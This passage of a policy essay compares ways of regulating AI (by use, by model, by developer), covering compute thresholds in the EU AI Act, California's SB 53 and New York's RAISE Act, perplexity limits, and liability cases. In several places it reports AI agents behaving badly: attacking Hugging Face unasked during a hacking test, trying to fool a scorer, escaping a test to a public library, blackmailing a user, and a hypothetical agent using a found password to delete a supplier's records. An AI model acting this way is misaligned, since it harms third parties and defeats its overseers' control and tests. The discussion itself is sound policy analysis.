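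The comparison with a motor fails most clearly for agents. An engineer who puts a motor in a blender has settled what it will do, but an accountant who gives an agent a command line and asks it to fix the payroll program has settled much less, because the agent may decide along the way to search the company's shared folders. Ng's definition also leaves out systems that are still being tested. Under it, an AI system that its developer is testing in a data centre, with no outside users, is only a technology, "essentially a piece of math". The models that broke into another company, Hugging Face, were at this stage.

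A defender of Ng could reply that the hacking test was itself an application, since OpenAI had connected the models to other software for a particular purpose. That is reasonable, but use-based rules would then have to cover what developers do in private before they have any customers. Ng's way of grading risk would also need to change, because he proposes stricter rules for applications with more users, and the OpenAI test had no public users. He argues that a company chatting with 100 million people creates much more risk than a research project with 100.

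### Whether safety is a property of the model

Ng's letter cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who made a more detailed case in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open a document, as ordinary work emails do every day. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Ng makes the same point about fake product reviews in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, doubting that a model could tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with the wording.

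Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem arises with disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise real news stories, which a propagandist could then put in a misleading context. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review an account's past requests, which reveal far more about a user's intentions than any single request.

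Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. They allow a few exceptions. For example, they want developers to train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used. The essay is mainly about misuse, but they expect the argument to apply, though less strongly, to many cases of accidents, reward hacking and hidden instructions that hijack a model.

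Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argued that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The companies' tests in 2026 support him, because harmful behaviour varied widely between models in the same setting and between settings for the same model.

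Separating safety from capability resolves part of the disagreement. Calling a model safe requires knowing how it will behave in every setting where people might use it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. But a single success is enough to show that a model can find a certain kind of security flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend that experts try to carry out attacks with the latest models, so that defenders get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead these tests because a developer may prefer not to discover dangerous uses it cannot prevent.

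Safety engineers have faced a similar problem with real motors. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety "downstream" when engineers assess it in a particular context of use, and "upstream" when developers assess it before anyone has fixed the use. For instance, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, it might be more important that maintenance staff can switch it off before they approach. One standard for cars lets engineers assess a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such an assessment of a flat electric motor. The team found it difficult because they had to consider every combination a carmaker might use, such as one motor per wheel or one on the rear axle.

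This supports Ng's view that it is hard to judge a component by itself. But McDermid and colleagues still want developers to assess their models and pass on what they learn about how those models fail, so that the people who build one into a ship or a hospital system can work out what a failure would do there. They also warn about common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data will probably share weaknesses. If hospitals, banks and shipping companies all build on one model, each industry's regulator could approve products without noticing that those in the other industries have the same flaw.

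Shared flaws also affect Ng's estimate of catastrophic risk. As an illustration, he gives a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to achieve that goal. The product is one in 10 million over a century. But if the other systems share its fault, they are much less likely to raise the alarm. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators found no agent that had alerted a human. Those agents all came from one company, so this is only weak evidence about how rival systems would behave.

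### Why models may need rules of their own

Some dangers arise before anyone has put a model to use. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, noted that governments can inspect finished cars because a faulty brake line hardly matters to the public until the car is on the road. He argued that an AI system, by contrast, might gain access to outside computers while its developer was still testing it, and the Hugging Face attack three years later happened during a test.

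Ball and Ramakrishnan add that customers can do little about faults that come from training. If a model has learnt to deceive people, an accountant who uses it will probably not notice the fault and could not fix it. A use-based rule makes even less sense when the user is the victim, such as when an AI system blackmails the person it works for. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expand on step 4, arguing that to regulate frontier AI by its uses, legislators would need to identify the main risks of each use in advance, including uses in kinds of business or science that do not exist yet.

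Use-based rules can also impose a heavier burden than their supporters expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill that would have required paperwork for any AI system with a material effect on access to jobs, loans or other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. A model-based rule could instead place duties on a few developers rather than on millions of users. It could also apply only to models above a minimum training cost, which a later version of SB 1047 set at $100 million. This partly answers Perault's concern about startups.

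### Problems with regulating models

Open-weight models, whose connection strengths anyone can download, are especially hard to regulate. Ng points out that no known defence stops people from retraining such a model to remove its safeguards. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting the release of the most capable closed models would gain little time, because open-weight models are only months behind. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open models too, and perhaps license every release. They compare this with the American government's attempt to limit encryption software in case criminals used it. Courts and officials eventually undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

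The encryption example shows that governments can overestimate a danger, but it does not show that they are doing so now. Open weights are also a reason to check a model early, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some checks on models, and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

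Regulators who apply rules to models must also decide which models to cover. Most proposals use the amount of computation used in training, because regulators can measure it more easily than danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. That compromise may not last. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that was better at coding than many larger ones. It almost certainly used too little training computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. Such models improve when given more time to work on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

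Legislators could apply the rule directly to any model with a dangerous capability, instead of using a stand-in for capability. But then a company could escape the rule by not testing for that capability, or by keeping the results to itself. Lorica raises a similar problem with proposals to ban AI systems that improve themselves. He asks whether a ban would apply to a company that used a coding agent to improve its training software, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban unless that question had a clear answer.

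Tests before release also have limits. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, every context and every tool the model might use, including tools not yet invented when they certify it. This is step 4 again, but here it counts against model-based rules, because nobody can test all of a model's uses without being able to list them. Korzekwa gives an extreme example of a misleading test, from an experiment with simulated organisms. A researcher measured each mutant in a separate test environment, to eliminate those that reproduced faster. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped reproducing while they were in it.

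The Fortune article therefore proposes continuous oversight of how systems behave in real use. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, would focus on who can access the most sensitive capabilities, and suggests considering identity checks like those banks run on new customers. He is sceptical of plans to have licensed private firms certify whole AI systems, partly because developers would pay the firms that judge them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their products. Identity checks would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI knew who was running the test.

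American developers could also challenge a licensing law in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose making the rules depend on who develops the model. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. American law therefore regulates many banks as organisations but approves medicines one at a time.

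A developer-based rule could cover risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as a company's failure to guard its research secrets or vet its staff. It could also cover models that are dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that is a skilled agent but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has some. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things together that testing a single agent might not have revealed.

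Regulators would also not have to decide when a change to a model makes it a new one, because the company would report at intervals on any dangerous behaviour it had found in systems it was training, storing or selling. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the warning signs it saw weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A report might not have prevented the attack, because some of OpenAI's staff did not realise how important those signs were.

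Spending is also only a rough guide to danger. A company could split its budget among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading developers that the trick would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to developers that spend far less. They think large developers would still need special rules then, but they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

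Their proposal is also closer to Ng's than it seems. Ng told the Senate that the largest platforms should have to be more open with researchers and journalists, a duty that depends on the company as well as the use.

### Three harms compared

The three approaches cover different harms. In this table, the hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the agent attacks a company that nobody told it to attack.

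| Harm | Use-based rules | Model-based rules | Developer-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Cover it, whatever software the employer uses | Usually miss it, because the model may be small and the bias may come from the employer's data | Usually miss it, because the employer or a small supplier makes the important choices |
| Criminal's misuse | Let courts punish the criminal, but do little to prevent the crime | Can require safeguards, but miss requests that look harmless and copies that users have altered | Can require large companies to watch for suspicious accounts, but miss copies that users run themselves |
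| Agent's unrequested attack | Miss it in internal tests, and in ordinary use unless the law covers the customer's purpose | Can cover it if the model meets the threshold and the duties start before release | Can cover it, including in internal tests, if the company is large enough |

Use-based rules are best for the hiring tool. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recounts how regulators applied employment, credit and housing rules to predictive software for years before ChatGPT. For the agent's attack, whether the same rules applied would depend on the job the agent had been given, which has little to do with the danger. If the accountant's payroll agent broke into a supplier's computers, a law that covered medicine and hiring but not bookkeeping would not apply, even though the same agent could have done the same damage while sorting job applications.

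Lawmakers can regulate both uses and models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recommends special rules for the most powerful systems in addition to rules on uses. Even combined, these rules would do little about a dangerous model that a small foreign developer had released for anyone to download. For such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen the likely targets, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids rely on. These measures can work even if nobody knows which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker was a person.

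## How current laws measure the danger of a general-purpose model

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place special duties on developers of the most capable models, however customers use them. Under each law, whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. British regulators instead apply existing laws on finance, competition, online services and personal data to AI agents.

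### The EU's separate tests for uses and models

The EU's AI Act began as a law that regulated AI systems by their use. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are defined largely by their intended use. A system is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while a very strong chess engine is not.

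Late in the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, regardless of how the company puts it on the market.

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators should evaluate with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, explains that these capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model that qualified in 2025 might not qualify in 2027,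 even if its capabilities had not changed.

In the EU, computation is only a starting point. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* start with the model's size, its training data and the computation used. They also cover tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission can therefore consider whether a model runs as an agent with a command line.

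A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet their duties. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This can happen without misuse, so the Code goes well beyond the view that AI is just a tool. It also asks companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, as well as its capabilities.

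The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. So although the law began by regulating uses, it currently has more force over models than over uses, apart from its bans on a few practices.

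### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The heaviest duties apply only to developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

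The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
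- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Someone could misuse a chatbot to get help with a weapon. A model can also attack a computer network or evade control without any malicious user, and in these cases the legal test is what the model does. A prosecutor has to prove intent to convict a person of theft, but this definition requires only that the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it, so no one has to decide whether a machine has a mind.

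Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the state measures computation and leaves it to the developers to measure capability and decide what level of it counts as dangerous.

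The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. It was a cyberattack that no person supervised, which is a kind of conduct the definition covers, but it killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause that would most plausibly have covered it concerns models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers agents that tried to fool a scorer during a hacking test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it a month after the attack became public.

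New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment the following March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computation. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says they require identical frameworks and reports.

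New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. MultiState notes that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from earlier drafts. New York, like California, will therefore depend heavily on what companies find and report about themselves.

### Why lawmakers count computation

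SB 53 helps explain why lawmakers use computation as a stand-in for capability. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Computation does well on all three criteria. A company has to budget for it in advance, and an inspector could in principle check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

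Capability does badly on the same criteria, because nobody can test a model before it exists and tests can miss some of its abilities. Computation is also a reasonable guide to capability as long as training methods stay the same, because models trained with more of it are generally better. When methods improve, a model can reach the same level of capability with less computation.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and many had used "considerably less" than that amount (quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). The figures include reinforcement learning, so they are comparable with California's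 threshold.

The same model can therefore have a very different legal status in Europe and the United States.

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise | Not a frontier model |
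| 5 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise | A frontier model |

Most of the 2026 Claude models are in the upper two rows. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how many are also below the EU's threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement.

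In California, a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the company has to publish a report before release only for its frontier models. If one of its smaller models caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under these provisions.

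Europe's lower threshold only delays the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds would therefore add just over two years. The newest models might still exceed both thresholds because developers also buy more chips. But new models with the abilities of 2026 would fall below both, and a model that can break into a hospital's computers would still be dangerous after better models appear.

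Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the article's thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Anthropic wants lower American thresholds too, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computation its competitors use.

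David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he placed the threshold about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened that comparison by showing that some frontier models were less than ten times above the threshold, and possibly not above it. A legislature could largely avoid the burden on small companies by combining the lower threshold with a revenue test, as Anthropic's proposal for large developers would allow.

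### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

If computation is becoming a worse stand-in for ability, lawmakers or companies could try to measure ability more directly. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Models read text in short fragments, and before each one they assign a probability to every fragment that could come next. Suppose a line of code continues with three fragments, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric average. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each correct fragment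 a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI measures it on some of its own computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small numerical change took more than three years and a great deal of the field's progress.

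Perplexity can reveal progress that a count of operations would miss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If much of the acceleration came from better methods, a regulator who tracked only computation would have underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

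Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go beyond a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in a company post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

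Kaplan welcomed the data but raised several objections. The most important is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit on perplexity would have treated all three as equally capable.

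If such a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns in his post "may be a more dangerous path". Evidence from agents that learnt to cheat for rewards gives this worry some support. Kaplan also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so nobody can compare their figures directly. He suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a check that OpenAI's posts do not mention.

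Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, and a regulator using this measure would judge it to be very weak. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it.

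They still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard to improve on. They think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, since a third party could prepare one set of test text for everyone. That seems right, but perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is harder to fix. California's count of operations does better here because it includes every stage of training. Perplexity is also measured before anyone has turned the model into an agent, so it doesn't measure the agent's access to accounts or how often it will try to do harm.

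### How the AI Act applies to agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act suits ordinary software better than agents. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave large discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

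An agent like this is an AI system under the Act, but probably not a high-risk one, because running a shop is not among the listed purposes. The same is probably true of the accountant's payroll agent, unless the employer also has it rank job applicants.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the deeper problem is that the Act assumes that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. An agent can take on tasks that nobody foresaw, using software from several companies. The firm that trained the model may not know which accounts a customer has connected to the agent, and the customer may not know how the model behaves when it gets stuck. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is difficult when people buy a product so that they do not have to watch it.

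These criticisms apply mainly to the use-based part of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself barely addresses malicious misuse of agents, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires extensive safeguards against it. So the rules on models fill some of the gaps in the rules on uses, at least for agents built on the most capable models.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

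The incidents of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests, which raised the question of whether the rules cover such testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the journalist Soares (2026) describes the debate that followed. The European Commission maintained that it had "everything in place" and said that companies must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

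Legal experts were less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing something on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Act's definition supports this doubt because it excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. An order to withdraw a model from sale would also have no effect if the company had never sold it.

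The Commission's own practice gives its reading some support. It has said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. If the Act covers that incident, its reporting duties can apply to a test. But the case also shows that a legal duty to report an incident does not guarantee that regulators will hear about it.

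Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, doubted that market restrictions would prevent further incidents, since a company can announce that it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators specify the precautions they might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem. Limiting a model's access this way would help even if nobody had measured its capability correctly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but not enough staff, expertise and political support to act immediately.

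### Personal agents in Britain

British regulators have concentrated on what agents do for consumers. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority, the media regulator Ofcom and the Information Commission's Office issued a joint statement that existing law applies to AI agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) describes the open letter they published in November about personal agents such as Meta's Muse. In it, the regulators urged companies to talk to them "early and openly" before launching agents in the UK, and complained that some had not done so consistently.

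A week later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for agents in financial services. It addresses them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That matters because the company that builds a personal agent may not be a bank, even if the agent moves its customers' money.

This approach needs no threshold, so a small model that empties someone's bank account concerns the FCA as much as a large one does. It also needs no new law. But before the regulators can judge whether an agent can safely handle payments, they have to find out what it can do, and their letter suggests that companies have not always helped.

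Dividing responsibilities by use can also leave gaps. Loosemore points out that the four regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, but people will also send agents to deal with public services, where mistakes can be serious and hard to correct. As of mid-November, he knew of no senior figure in the British government who had published a position on how it would respond to these agents.

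## Whether calling AI an agent lets its makers escape blame

The British regulators' approach only works if somebody is legally responsible for what an agent does. Critics of the word "agent" fear that it weakens this responsibility, because a company can say that the AI, not the company, chose the harmful step. Margaryan objected to Harari partly for this reason. A related worry is that people may trust software too much, or judge its maker too gently, if journalists write about it as though it were a person.

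The September 2026 BBC headline "Rogue OpenAI Agent 'Infiltrated' Australian Government Website in World First" shows why critics worry about calling AI an agent. People usually say "rogue" of an employee or soldier who has disobeyed, so the word makes OpenAI sound like an employer let down by its staff. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits, cites the headline in a footnote. The nonprofits also write that AI models "acted without human intervention", but they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. So people can describe a machine as acting by itself and still blame the company behind it, though courts and the public may not.

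### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and another page of the site gave the correct rule. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

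Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In its February 2024 decision, quoted in Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that the tribunal also found that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

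The case is a limited test because the chatbot only answered questions, apparently nobody gave evidence about how it worked, and other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Air Canada also barely explained its argument, and the tribunal interpreted it as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But the argument would have been just as bad if the chatbot had been an agent. Companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers, so the airline would have owed Moffatt the same money if a call-centre worker had given him the wrong rule.

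### Hiring software and spreadsheets

Workday tried to avoid liability for its job-screening software by calling it a tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

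Mobley argued that Workday, the company rather than its software, was the employers' "agent" in the legal sense. American employment discrimination laws treat an employer's agents as employers, so Workday could be liable if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

Workday replied that it merely provided a tool that applied the employers' own criteria. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Rejections that Mobley had received outside business hours helped support this allegation.

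In her ruling, Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire (Law and the Workplace, *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*, 2024). She also worried that if Workday were right, there might be cases in which "no party would be liable for intentional discrimination" (Golden, 2024). Suppose that a vendor secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not have intended this, and the law would not cover the vendor.

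In May 2025 Lin let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country, in a case that Chang associates with about 1.1 billion applications. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. But Lin's reasoning contradicts the critics' fear, because it leaves a vendor more exposed to liability as its software does more of the deciding. She considered what job the employers had given the software and did not need to ask whether it had a mind.

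### California's ban on one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred people who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from defending themselves in civil cases by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, the state assembly member who wrote the bill, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

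AB 316 is compatible with the view that AI is more than a tool and can cause harm autonomously, since it only stops defendants from using this as an excuse. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The injured person also still needs a reason why the defendant is liable. The usual one is the state's general rule, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

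Suppose an accountant's payroll agent finds a manager's password in a shared folder, uses it to get into a supplier's system, and deletes the supplier's records. The supplier sues both the accountant's employer and the company that developed the agent. Neither can defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the developer could argue that the employer should not have left the password in a shared folder, and the employer could argue that it could not have known the agent would use it.

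Much of the case would then depend on what each defendant knew, or should have known, about the agent's capabilities and tendencies. Anthropic's tests with simulated jobs would make it harder for a developer to persuade a court that an agent's attempt to cross a boundary was a surprise. Tests of capabilities and tendencies can therefore help establish blame after an accident as well as prevent one.

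### Software as a product in Europe

European legislators treat AI systems as products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the 1985 rules on defective products and extends them to software, including AI systems. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. That is one day earlier than the original text implied, because the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old rules unless a later update modifies them substantially, as Product Law Perspective (2026) points out.

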